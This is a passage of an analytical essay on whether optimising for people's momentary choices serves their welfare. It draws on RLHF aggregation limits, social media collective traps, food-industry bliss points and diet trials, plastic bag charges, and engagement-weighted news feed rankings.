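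Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far training on comparisons can fall short of the best possible average value. They assume that people sometimes pick the answer they like less, and do so more often when they care little about the difference. Comparisons then carry some information about how strongly people feel, but not enough to guarantee the best average. If people pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and each person makes one comparison, then in the worst case no training method can achieve more than about 40% of the best possible average value.

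A method called Nash learning reaches this limit. It searches for the mixture of answers that does best in head-to-head votes against any other mixture, so it would pick A in the example, with or without the paraphrase. As people's choices become more consistent, RLHF's worst-case loss grows at least twice as fast as Nash learning's, and it grows exponentially when developers require the model to stay close to its starting point. Typical losses may be much smaller.

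### Users who vote more often

Companies often count interactions instead of people. Suppose a service has 10 heavy users, who each click 50 times a day, and 90 light users, who each click twice. The heavy users make 500 of the 680 daily clicks, or 74%. The service then tests a new layout, which 8 of the heavy users and 18 of the light users prefer. If everyone clicks only on the layout they prefer, the new one gets 436 clicks, or 64% of the total, although only 26% of users prefer it.

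If each view counts as a vote, the people with the most votes may be those whose behaviour is the poorest guide to their welfare. In the example based on Kleinberg and colleagues' model, impulse lengthened the average session from five items to nine. An impulsive person therefore has almost twice as much influence, and all the extra votes come from items they would rather have skipped.

Counting each person once would correct this, but heavy users may deserve some extra weight if they have more at stake. In the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, daily users of TikTok wanted about $23 more to quit alone than less frequent users, and daily users of Instagram about $14 more. But frequency of use was a weaker and less certain predictor of how students felt about everyone quitting. Heavy use therefore seems to be a better indicator of how much a person would lose by quitting alone than of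 how much they gain from the product's existence.

Adding up users' choices leaves out people who never use the product. The students who did not use TikTok would have given up an average of $65 to make others quit, more than the users would have given up.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that even unanimous approval can be misleading. He imagines the people of a poor, traditional country deciding whether to build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and habits to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing else.

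Suppose each group thinks the outcome it hopes for is 80% likely, and values that outcome at 10 and the other at −10. Both groups expect the bridge to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6, so everyone votes for it. But whichever outcome occurs, one group will end up with −10. Nobody has been impulsive or irrational. Mongin concludes that the vote gives an outside observer no reason for or against building the bridge. The observer would first have to find out which prediction is right and whose values should count.

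Something similar could happen when two people give a chatbot's vague answer a thumbs-up because each reads it as supporting their own plan. Their ratings are the same, but they have approved different advice.

Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. In his version, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the destruction and the other only the comfort, but each accepts both effects. This version is a less convincing objection to counting votes, because both groups get a result they judge better on balance, and neither will later discover anything that would change its mind.

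### Can people simply leave?

A serious objection is that nobody is forced to use TikTok. If a product makes its customers worse off, they can leave, and a rival can make money by offering them something better. This objection is largely right for some of the problems above.

Markets deal well with differences in taste. In the example where 60% gain 1 and 40% lose 5, a company could sell both the old and the new version, so the majority would keep its gain and nobody would lose. Prices also reflect how much people care, though they reflect how much money people have too. A vote about a single product, or a single chatbot trained for everyone, neither gives people different versions nor reflects how much they care.

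Competition protects customers less reliably from a temptation they share. People who notice that a product is bad for them may quit, as they do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. But if customers choose between versions A and B while B is tempting them, a company that offers only A will lose business. It has a better chance of winning customers with A if they choose in advance, for instance when they buy a yearly subscription.

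One person cannot solve a collective trap by leaving. The customer who gives up the 10-cent choice still bears the costs that the other 999 impose. Switching to a rival may not help either, since a social app is of little use to someone whose friends don't use it. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if they alone left it.

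Competition can add to the problem. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, point out that a company can increase demand for its product by making life worse for people who don't have it. One possible example is that iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which makes it obvious who does not own an iPhone. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 91% of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year, but no single buyer can make that happen.

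A voluntary agreement to quit would also be fragile. TikTok users still wanted an average of $39 to deactivate when the other participants had offers to quit, so many would have liked everyone else to leave while they stayed. Solving Kahn's problem therefore seems to require a binding collective decision. Living Economics, an educational website, notes that only governments can offer voters such decisions, and that special interests or a lack of foresight often keep them from offering the right ones.

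A binding vote would also ignore how much people care. Of the Instagram users in the experiment, 46% were willing to give up money for a four-week shutdown. If the other 54% had voted against it, the shutdown would have been rejected, even though users were willing to give up $6 for it on average.

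## What does the design of processed food show?

Food companies were adjusting recipes to people's in-the-moment ratings long before websites ran A/B tests. Researchers have also fed people different diets for weeks and measured the effects, so food is a good case for comparing what people like with what happens to them afterwards.

### How to find a bliss point

Howard Moskowitz, an experimental psychologist who became a consultant to food companies, is known for a method of finding the recipe that people like most. In an interview with Retro Report, he describes giving people about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and asking them to rate how sweet each one tasted and how much they liked it. As the sugar increases, liking rises, levels off at a peak called the bliss point, and then falls.

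A simple formula for such a curve is:

liking = a + b × s − c × s²

Here s is grams of sugar per 100 ml, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the ratings. The ratings peak at s = b/(2c). As an invented example, suppose the average ratings of a drink fit 2 + 1.2s − 0.06s². The bliss point is then 10 grams per 100 ml, where the average rating is 8 out of 10.

Real projects vary several ingredients at once. Moss (2013), in *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food*, describes how Moskowitz developed a cherry and vanilla version of Dr Pepper. His firm prepared 61 slightly different formulas and ran 3,904 tastings in four American cities. Tasters rested for five minutes between sips and rated how much they liked each sample and how likely they were to buy it. According to Publishers Weekly, Moskowitz then used regression, a statistical way of fitting a curve to data, to find the best formula.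 The drink sold far better than its maker had expected.

The top of the curve was nearly flat. Moss reports that the company could save millions of dollars by using 1.69 ml of its sugary flavouring instead of 2 ml, without making the drink less appealing. In the invented example, cutting the sugar by 15% lowers the rating by only 0.14 points.

Suppose that each gram of sugar also lowers the drinker's later health by h points. The tastings measure b and c, but not h. The best amount for the drinker is now (b − h)/(2c). If h is 0.12, that is 9 grams, and the drink tastes almost the same. If h is 0.6, it is 5 grams. The rating then falls from 8 to 6.5, but the drinker gains 1.5 points overall because the health loss is 3 points smaller.

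If only one company moved to 5 grams, it would probably lose customers to a rival with a sweeter product. Geoffrey Bible, a former head of Philip Morris, which owned the food company Kraft, told Moss, "If we give them less, they'll buy less". Kraft tried a low-fat version of Lunchables, its packaged lunches for children, but it tasted worse and sold poorly. An agreement between companies could remove this disadvantage. In 1999 a Kraft executive, Michael Mudd, suggested to the heads of America's largest food companies that they might set industry-wide limits on salt, sugar and fat. According to people who were there, the head of General Mills replied that customers bought what tasted good, and the meeting ended without a plan.

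Bliss points can also change. Moss describes research at the Monell Chemical Senses Center that found that people who avoid salty food for long enough come to prefer less salt. The amount of salt people like in a company's tests therefore depends partly on what they have been eating.

People don't always eat the most of what they like best. Early in his career, Moskowitz worked for the US Army, which wanted soldiers to finish their rations. Soldiers liked strongly flavoured dishes such as turkey tetrazzini but soon tired of them. They could keep eating white bread, though it never excited them. Moss writes that the most successful snacks and soft drinks have enough flavour to attract people but no single strong taste that makes them stop. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, this makes them more moreish.

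Tuning a recipe to people's ratings can also serve them well. When Moskowitz studied spaghetti sauce for Prego in the 1980s, he found that about a third of Americans wanted an extra-chunky kind that supermarkets didn't sell, and Prego began to make it.

### New Coke and the trouble with sips

In April 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its main drink with a sweeter one. Coca-Cola's *History of Coca‑Cola* says the company's lead over its chief rival had been shrinking for 15 years, and that nearly 200,000 consumers had taken part in taste tests that favoured the new formula. According to The Branding Journal's *New Coke*, the margin was 53 to 47. The chief executive kept asking whether the data were flawed, so the company spent over $1 million on another 100,000 tests by a second firm, which gave the same result. With 100,000 tests, random error is only about 0.16 percentage points, so the preference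 was almost certainly real.

By June the company was receiving 8,000 angry calls a day, and in July it brought the old drink back.

One explanation is that a sweeter drink can taste better in a sip but become sickly over a whole can. In *Blink* (2005), Malcolm Gladwell quotes Carol Dollard, who had developed products for Pepsi, as saying that sip tests and tests in people's homes sometimes gave opposite results.

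The rival explanation is that people were attached to the brand, whatever it tasted like. Coca-Cola says that its tests missed this attachment. This explanation makes the company look good, but it also fits the events better. Customers protested within weeks, and the leader of one protest group reportedly preferred the new drink in blind tastings. Protests based on attachment to the brand don't show that people enjoyed the new drink less after drinking it for longer.

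Under both explanations, the tests had the same gap. Tasters said which sip they preferred, but the company was deciding whether to withdraw the old drink. A 53 to 47 result also doesn't show how strongly each side felt. Coca-Cola learned of its mistake quickly because angry customers telephoned. People who slowly gain weight are less likely to blame one product, so a similar mistake about their health could last much longer.

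### Two trials of ultra-processed diets

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested whether people eat more when their food is ultra-processed. The term comes from NOVA, which sorts foods by how manufacturers make them, and roughly means industrial products made from cheap ingredients and additives, with little whole food. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks, spending two on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered them about twice the food they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. The two diets offered the same calories and similar amounts of sugar, fat, salt and fibre.

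People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, but they rated its meals only about 5 points more pleasant on a 100-point scale. With so few participants, that difference could easily be due to chance, although the true difference could also be as large as 10 points. Participants also reported similar hunger and fullness on both diets, so it would have been hard to tell from their ratings that they were eating so much more on one of them.

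*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial with 55 overweight or obese staff of a London hospital. The researchers delivered food to the participants' homes for two eight-week periods. Both diets followed British guidelines for healthy eating, so the ultra-processed one included products such as breakfast cereals and healthier ready meals.

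| | Hall and colleagues | Dicken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change on the ultra-processed diet | +0.9 kg | −1.05% |
| Weight change on the less processed diet | −0.9 kg | −2.06% |
| Ratings of the less processed diet | Pleasantness not clearly different | Lower for taste and for preparation |
| People who quit during the ultra-processed diet | 0 | 0 |
| People who quit during the less processed diet | 0 | 10 |

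In the longer trial, the less processed diet did better on weight and reduced cravings more. But participants rated the ultra-processed diet higher for taste and convenience, and fewer of them quit it. A company that judged the diets by ratings and customer retention would have chosen the ultra-processed one.

Dicken and colleagues also asked participants to rate both diets after the trial, which makes their answers close to hindsight ratings. Participants rated the two diets about equally overall, and similarly for contentment and how easy each was to keep to. The extra weight loss did not make people prefer the less processed diet. But participants didn't know that weight was the main outcome, and they might have answered differently if they had seen the weight comparison.

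### Is processing the cause?

The diets in Hall and colleagues' trial differed in more than processing. The researchers matched the fibre in the two diets by dissolving supplements in drinks, which left the solid food in the ultra-processed diet with about 85% more calories per gram than the solid food in the unprocessed diet. People also ate the ultra-processed food faster, perhaps because it was softer. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a 2025 reanalysis of the trial, found that people on the unprocessed diet chose meals that were 57% heavier but had fewer calories, because they took more fruit and vegetables.

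Newer trials try to separate these causes. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that people eat quickly and one with textures that slow them down. Eating speed continued to affect how much people ate. Hall has also run a second trial, with four diets that vary in calories per gram and in the share of "hyperpalatable" foods, such as those high in both fat and sugar. He told CSPI, an American consumer group, that the first half of the participants ate about 1,000 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet high in both calories per gram and hyperpalatable foods than on the minimally processed diet.

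Processing may still have effects of its own. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*, reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin substantially more than another meal with nearly identical nutrients. But a change in insulin after one meal does not show that people will eat more or gain weight.

Reviewers disagree about what the trials prove. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a 2026 review, concludes that in the short term, people on ultra-processed diets consistently eat more and have worse weight outcomes. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, replies that none of the trials isolates the effect of processing, and that commentators have played down results such as the lower LDL cholesterol on Dicken and colleagues' ultra-processed diet. Ball (2026), in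 *What if we’ve got ultra-processed foods wrong?*, describes an analysis by Danish, Dutch and British researchers who found at best weak evidence that processing itself causes weight gain.

Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, go further and question the category. They cite a study that sorted 7,447 people in Spain into five groups by how much highly processed food they ate. When the researchers replaced NOVA with any of three rival definitions, fewer than a third of people stayed in the same group. They also point out that American obesity rose from about 12% to almost 35% between 1980 and 2016, while the share of highly processed food in the diet barely changed. They expect the effect in Hall's first trial to fade, because people on the ultra-processed diet ate a little less each day than the day before. But in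 the second week the difference between the diets was still 459 calories a day.

This dispute matters a great deal for a government that wants to tax or label ultra-processed food, but less for the question of whether momentary liking is a good target. If soft, calorie-dense food leads people to eat more than they would endorse, a company that adjusts texture and recipes to increase sales can cause harm whether or not "ultra-processed" is a useful category. However, none of the trials compared a recipe tuned by tastings with an untuned one, so the link between bliss points and overeating remains an inference.

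### Price, time and convenience

People have good reasons to buy processed food besides its taste. Hall and colleagues estimated that ingredients for 2,000 calories a day cost $106 a week for the ultra-processed meals and $151 for the unprocessed ones. Hall added in a press release (*Controlled study links processed food to increased calorie consumption*, Medical Xpress, 2019) that unprocessed meals also take skills, equipment and knowledge that poorer people may lack. Rutigliani and colleagues warn that removing preservatives would probably cause more food poisoning and waste.

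Lunchables began with a real problem. Bob Drane, who led their development, learned from group discussions with mothers that they most lacked time in the morning. He told Moss that he wished the product had been more nutritious but still considered it a positive contribution to people's lives. A parent who thinks it over might agree, and buy the packaged lunch again. The feeding trials cannot test whether parents would do so, because the researchers supplied all the food free.

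### Do eaters themselves reject the result?

Weight gain alone does not show that people regret what they ate. Better evidence comes from what they do to change their own eating.

GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. *The No-Hunger Games*, by Hristakeva, Liaukonytė and Feler, links a survey about these drugs to the purchase records of American households. Within six months of someone starting a drug, the household's grocery spending fell by 5% to 6%, and its spending on savoury snacks fell by about 10%. Many users pay for the drugs themselves and put up with nausea, so they seem to want a different appetite from the one they had.

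But wanting to weigh less does not make any particular meal a mistake. A hungry person may be right to eat a large dinner and still prefer to be less hungry, just as someone who insulates their house was not wrong to heat it before. Some users also take the drugs for diabetes, or because other people pressure them. The purchase data show that appetite drives some spending on snacks, but they do not measure how much of that spending people regret.

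People who accept a penalty for their own future choices give clearer evidence. The office workers who abandoned their plans to eat fruit did not have that option. In *Healthier by Precommitment*, Schwartz, Mochon and colleagues (2014) offered it to South African households that already received a 25% discount on healthy groceries. A household could agree to lose the discount in any month when it did not raise the healthy share of its shopping by five percentage points. Although there was no extra reward for agreeing, 36% of households did. Their healthy share rose by an average of 3.5 points, while households that declined showed no such increase. The average was below the target, so some households must have lost their discount in at least one month. Most households declined the offer, perhaps because they were content with their shopping or doubted that they could change it.

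Economists have tried to measure such mistakes. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023), in *Sin Taxes*, explain that a tax can correct internalities, the harm people do to themselves, as well as harm to others. In their 2019 study of sugary drinks, *Regressive Sin Taxes*, they surveyed American households whose purchases were already on record, testing people's knowledge of nutrition and asking whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. They compared otherwise similar households and estimated that the average household would buy 31% to 37% less if it had a dietitian's knowledge and no problems with self-control.

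To express this in money, they asked what price rise would have the same effect. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a drink costs 4 cents an ounce and each 1% rise in price cuts purchases by 1.3%. A rise of 1 cent, or 25%, would cut purchases by about a third, so the internality is about 1 cent an ounce, which is close to the study's main estimate. After adding the costs to other people and considering the effect on poorer households, the three economists estimated that the best tax was between 1 and 2.1 cents an ounce.

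The estimate relies heavily on the survey answers. People who drink a lot of soda may say that they drink too much only because they have heard that it is unhealthy, even if they would not choose to drink less. The comparison would then count some of their ordinary taste for soda as a lack of self-control. The estimate also combines ignorance with temptation, although better information might correct the ignorance without a tax.

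People who regret their own habits may still not want a government to correct those habits. *Preferences over sin taxes* (2022) reports fairly low support for taxes on sugary drinks, partly because people object to paternalism and to the burden on poorer households. These objections influenced their answers more than what the tax would cost them personally. But support rose significantly when the researchers explained the reasoning behind corrective taxes, so some people's initial answers were not their considered views.

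## What does throwaway packaging show?

The buyer of throwaway packaging gets nearly all of the benefit while other people bear nearly all of the harm, whereas people who eat more than they meant to bear most of the harm themselves. A plastic salad tray looks good on the shelf, costs a few cents and protects the leaves on the way home. A day later it is in the bin or a river, and the harm is spread over so many people that the buyer's own share is too small to influence the choice.

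A company that compares two package designs by their sales learns which one shoppers find cheaper, handier or more attractive, but almost nothing about the waste each one creates.

The world produced 353 million tonnes of plastic waste in 2019, according to the OECD's *Plastic pollution is growing relentlessly as waste management and recycling fall short*. Packaging made up 40% of it, about 140 million tonnes, and only 9% of all plastic waste was recycled. The OECD's *Policy Scenarios for Eliminating Plastic Pollution by 2040* (2024) projects that without stronger policies, the plastic waste that people litter, dump or dispose of badly will rise from 81 million tonnes in 2020 to 119 million in 2040. The American charity Pew (2025) and its partners have higher estimates for plastic pollution, which they expect to grow from 130 to 280 million tonnes a year within 15 years.

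Recycling has not kept up with the growth in plastic packaging, even in Europe. According to Eurostat's *Plastic packaging waste in the EU* (2026), the average person in the EU produced 35.9 kg of plastic packaging waste in 2024, of which 15.3 kg was recycled. Between 2014 and 2024, recycling grew by 3.4 kg per person, while waste grew by 6.1 kg. The unrecycled amount therefore rose from 17.9 to 20.6 kg, even though the recycling rate improved.

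### What shoppers say and what they carry home

In *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior*, Thomas, Sautkina and colleagues (2019) measured opinions and behaviour. They surveyed people before and after October 2015, when large shops in England had to start charging 5 pence for a single-use plastic bag. They also stood outside four supermarkets in Bristol and recorded what shoppers were carrying.

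A month before the charge began, 52% of the English respondents supported it, according to a Cardiff University report on the research. But that summer, 55% of the Bristol shoppers left with single-use plastic bags, and only 28% had brought any reusable ones. The survey and the observations covered different people, so they don't show how many supporters of the charge were taking free bags.

Shoppers who took free bags while supporting a charge for them were not necessarily hypocrites. Thomas and colleagues cite figures showing that British supermarket shoppers used 8.5 billion bags in 2014, which produced 58,000 tonnes of waste, or about 7 grams a bag. One shopper refusing a bag would have prevented almost no waste, while a charge on everyone could prevent thousands of tonnes.

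### The loud SunChips bag

A greener package can also fail because it is annoying to use. Frito-Lay, PepsiCo's snack company, put its SunChips crisps in a compostable bag made from plants. The Gazette dates the launch to April 2009, though some accounts say 2010. The new material was stiffer, which made the bag very noisy. Packaging World's *SunChips relaunched in quieter compostable bag* puts the volume at 85 decibels and reports that sales fell by nearly 11%. A Facebook group called "Sorry But I Can't Hear You Over This SunChips Bag" drew 44,000 followers.

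In October 2010 the company returned every flavour except Original to the old packaging, as GreenBiz's *SunChips Buries Noisy Green Packaging For Now* (2010) reported. A spokeswoman told The Gazette, "We need to listen to our consumers". She also said some customers had thanked the company for the bag.

People eating the crisps heard the noise with every handful. The environmental benefit of each bag was tiny, was shared by everyone, and depended on somebody composting the bag. But the episode is weaker evidence than it first appears, because nobody seems to have measured how many buyers valued the compostable bag, and other things may have contributed to the fall in sales. Even if the noise caused the whole fall, Frito-Lay kept about 89% of its sales, so most buyers put up with the bag. Some complaints were also about other people's comfort. Another Facebook group was for people who wanted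 SunChips while a roommate was asleep.

The conflict turned out to be partly an engineering problem. In early 2011 Frito-Lay introduced a quieter compostable bag, which The Christian Science Monitor covered at the time in *SunChips bag Still green. Now quieter*. Packaging World gives its volume as 70 decibels. That is 15 decibels lower than the earlier bag, or about one-thirtieth of the sound power.

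### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff offered an influential explanation of why people buy things they would vote to ban. In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, a 1981 law review article, he argued that people judge differently as consumers and as citizens. In a passage quoted in *Environmental Ethics*, he says he once bribed a judge to fix some traffic tickets and was glad to keep his licence, but helped vote the judge out at the next election. He also bought drinks in throwaway bottles while urging his state senator to outlaw the bottles.

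Sagoff does not say he regretted the bribe or the bottles, so his case differs from that of the Amsterdam office workers who planned to eat fruit and then took a Mars bar. They changed their minds about the same snack, whereas Sagoff could stand by both his purchase and his vote, because the purchase concerned his own convenience and the vote concerned the rules for everybody.

An economist might reply that Sagoff has only one set of preferences and is caught in a collective trap, like the students who kept using TikTok but would have paid for everyone to quit. On this view, researchers could measure what citizens want by asking how much they would pay for the collective result, as Bursztyn and colleagues did.

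Sagoff rejects that method. According to Keat, who criticizes him, Sagoff thinks that environmental decisions should rest on ethical, aesthetic, cultural and political values, and objects to treating these values as one more preference in a cost-benefit analysis. A juror who votes to convict is making a claim about what the defendant did, so it would be absurd to ask how much she would pay for the verdict. *Four Dogmas of Environmental Economics* (Sagoff, 1994) also disputes the assumption that people always choose what they expect to benefit them.

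Both views predict that people may support a charge on something they keep taking for free.

### Bag charges in Ireland and England

Ireland introduced a levy of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags in 2002. *Plastic Bag Levy in Ireland*, by Anastasio and Nix, describes a 1999 government survey of about 1,000 people in which 40% said they would pay nothing for a bag and only 8% said they would pay more than 7.6 cents. The OECD puts the average at about 2.4 cents, less than a sixth of the levy.

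| | Before the charge | After the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Bags used per person per year, Ireland | 328 | 21 at first, 31 by 2006 |
| Support for the levy, Ireland | Not measured | 91% after a year |
| Shoppers seen with single-use plastic bags, Bristol | 55% | 21% |
| Support for the charge, England | 52% | 60% after one month, 62% after six |

The Irish figure of 328 comes from the Centre for Public Impact's *Charging for plastic carrier bags in England*. Convery, McDonnell and Ferreira (2007) estimate in *The most popular tax in Europe* that plastic bag use fell by around 90%. The government raised the levy to 22 cents in 2007 after use crept up again. Anastasio and Nix report that plastic bags fell from an estimated 5% of Irish litter in 2001 to 0.13% in 2015.

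The Irish surveys covered different questions, so they don't show that the public opposed the levy and then changed its mind. Respondents to the earlier survey said what they would pay for a bag, while respondents to the later one said whether they favoured the levy. Someone could consistently answer "nothing" and "yes". The 91% also comes from the department responsible for the levy, which had spent €358,000 on publicity for it. Even so, only 6% were against the levy, mainly because they missed having bags at home or got frustrated when they forgot their own.

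The English evidence is better because Thomas and colleagues asked the same people the same question three times. They also had a comparison group in Wales, which had charged for bags since 2011. The share of shoppers with single-use plastic bags fell by more than half in Bristol but hardly changed in Cardiff, going from 17% to 18%. According to the government's *10p plastic bag charge introduced in England*, sales of these bags in the main supermarkets eventually fell by 95%.

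All income groups cut their bag use at a similar rate, although a 5 pence charge should matter less to richer shoppers. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the charge worked largely by interrupting a habit. One man told them he now noticed that he was paying for something he would use for only "a few minutes". If they are right, many shoppers had simply been taking what the cashier offered, like the party guests who ate crisps without noticing, and they wanted the bags far less than the billions taken for free suggested.

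The reason support rose is less clear. People may have found the charge easier to live with than they expected, which would make their later answers better informed. They may also have come to approve of what they now had to do, which Thomas and colleagues connect with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding views that clash with one's behaviour. Support also rose in Wales and Scotland in the same month, although nothing had changed for shoppers there, so news coverage of the English charge probably explains part of the increase.

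Bag charges fit Sagoff's distinction well, since a majority in England supported a charge on bags that most shoppers were still taking. But they cannot show whether his explanation or the economist's is better. They also address only a small part of the problem. The 58,000 tonnes of British bags came to about 0.9 kg per person, compared with the 35.9 kg of plastic packaging that each person in the EU throws away. The OECD finds that most rules on single-use plastics cover items like bags, and that such rules reduce litter more than they reduce plastic use.

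Support for bag charges may make wider rules easier to pass. In the English survey, people whose support for the bag charge grew by one point on a five-point scale tended to become about 0.2 points more favourable to a charge on heavily packaged goods. There was no such link with support for higher fuel taxes.

The EU's wider packaging regulation has applied since 12 August 2026 (Green, Bee and Dictus, *EU Packaging and Packaging Waste Regulation Begins Application*, 2026). One of its later requirements is that all packaging be recyclable by 2030, according to the European Commission's *Packaging & Packaging Waste Regulation*. Packaging Europe's *EU Council and Parliament simplify PPWR’s authorized representative rules* (2026) reports a provisional deal to suspend, until January 2032, a rule that producers must appoint a representative in every member state they serve.

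### When considered opinions are wrong

One woman interviewed by Thomas and colleagues objected to shops that sell four apples in a foam dish wrapped in plastic. "I don't think there's any need for all that plastic," she said. This was a considered view, and many people share it. Whether it is correct depends on how much food the wrapping saves.

Suppose that growing and transporting a vegetable does 100 units of environmental harm and its wrapper does 1. The wrapper is worth using if it keeps more than one vegetable in 100 from being thrown away. Empa, a Swiss research institute, estimated that the film on a cucumber shipped from Spain to Switzerland accounts for about 1% of the cucumber's total environmental impact, and that the film prevents enough waste to do nearly five times as much good as harm. The woman may well be right about apples. WRAP, a British environmental charity, found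 in 2022 that plastic packs did little to keep several kinds of uncut fruit and vegetables fresh, and that selling them loose let people buy only what they would eat.

Intuition can also mislead people about what should replace plastic. A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. In 2011 the Environment Agency, a British government body, used this method to calculate how many times shoppers would have to use another kind of bag before it did less damage to the climate than thin plastic ones.

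| Replacement bag | Uses needed if shoppers throw the plastic bags away after one trip | Uses needed if they reuse about 40% of the plastic bags as bin liners |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 3 | 4 |
| Cotton | 131 | 173 |

Someone who shops once a week would need two and a half years to reach 131 uses. Reuse of plastic bags also matters. After the Irish levy began, a manufacturer of bin liners reported substantially higher sales, according to an answer in Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2005). Some households had evidently been reusing their free bags.

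Similarly, a glass bottle used once often causes more greenhouse gas emissions than a plastic one, because glass is heavy to transport and takes a lot of heat to make. Refilling the bottle many times can reverse the result.

Governments, like shoppers, can make these mistakes. Ireland exempted paper bags from its levy. Anastasio and Nix report that environmental groups criticised this as unscientific, that there was little information about the effects of paper bags, and that there was no satisfactory way to measure how often people reused durable ones. So the 91% who favoured the levy could see that there was less litter, but they could not have known whether the levy had reduced environmental harm overall.

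Litter is a good reason to prefer paper or cotton bags even if they do worse on climate, and the Environment Agency's climate figures leave it out. A shopper can learn from a life-cycle assessment that a cotton bag needs 131 uses, but she has to judge for herself how much extra carbon dioxide a cleaner beach is worth. But if she buys a new cotton bag every few months because she cares about the climate, she makes the problem worse even though she is acting on her considered opinion.

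## What do news feeds and streaming services show?

A news feed is different for each user, whereas a supermarket offers every customer the same salad tray. The company that runs the feed keeps adjusting the mix to what the user has just tapped, watched or skipped, and it learns almost entirely from these momentary preferences. A bad result can harm the user, other people or both.

### How a feed ranks posts

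When someone opens a social app, the company has far more posts than the person could read. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this person is to respond to each post in various ways. The company multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Watch time fits the same formula, with predicted seconds in place of a probability. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter was predicting ten kinds of response in April 2023, including replying, watching a video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

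Twitter published its weights that month. A like counted for 0.5 and a reply for 13.5, so a reply was worth 27 likes. A report to the moderators counted for −369, so a post with a 1% chance of drawing a report needed about a 27% chance of a reply to offset that.

The formula used personal probabilities but the same weights for everyone. A reply counted the same whether the person wrote it happily or angrily. Someone who replies mostly when angry would therefore tend to see more posts that make them angry.

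### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive watching. He cited research on well-being and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The company was trying to move its objective closer to reflective welfare.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used leaked documents to report Facebook's new points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. The example below applies those weights to two posts, using invented probabilities.

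| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji reaction | Chance of a substantial comment | Score if every response counts as 1 | Score with the 2018 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| An angry political post | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The photo draws twice as many responses, but the political post ranks first. Facebook had chosen long comments as a proxy for meaningful conversation, but arguments also produce long comments.

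Hagey and Horwitz report that political parties in Europe told Facebook they had shifted towards attacking their opponents because such posts now reached more people. An ordinary A/B test would probably miss this effect, because the new weights have changed what everyone writes and both groups of users in the test draw on the same supply of posts.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook later cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero, in September 2020, after its data scientists had linked the emoji to misinformation. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and they were as active as before. The extra weight on anger had apparently not helped Facebook even by its own measure of success. The leaked documents are a partial record, however, and do not show how much of the hostility on Facebook came from the 2018 weights.

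### Asking people about their own tweets

In February 2023, Milli and her colleagues tested whether Twitter users would have picked a different feed for themselves. They recruited 806 American users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

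| Measure | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility in the tweets towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

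If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet chosen by the ranking was angrier than about 68% of the newest-first tweets. A difference of 0.06 would put it above only 52% of them.

Overall, people slightly preferred the posts Twitter chose for them, but they disliked the political ones, which were angrier and more partisan than what the accounts they followed had been posting. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the service, so an engineer who looked only at time spent would have seen no sign that people disliked the political posts it chose.

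The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had judged. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People were therefore partly choosing not to see tweets from their political opponents.

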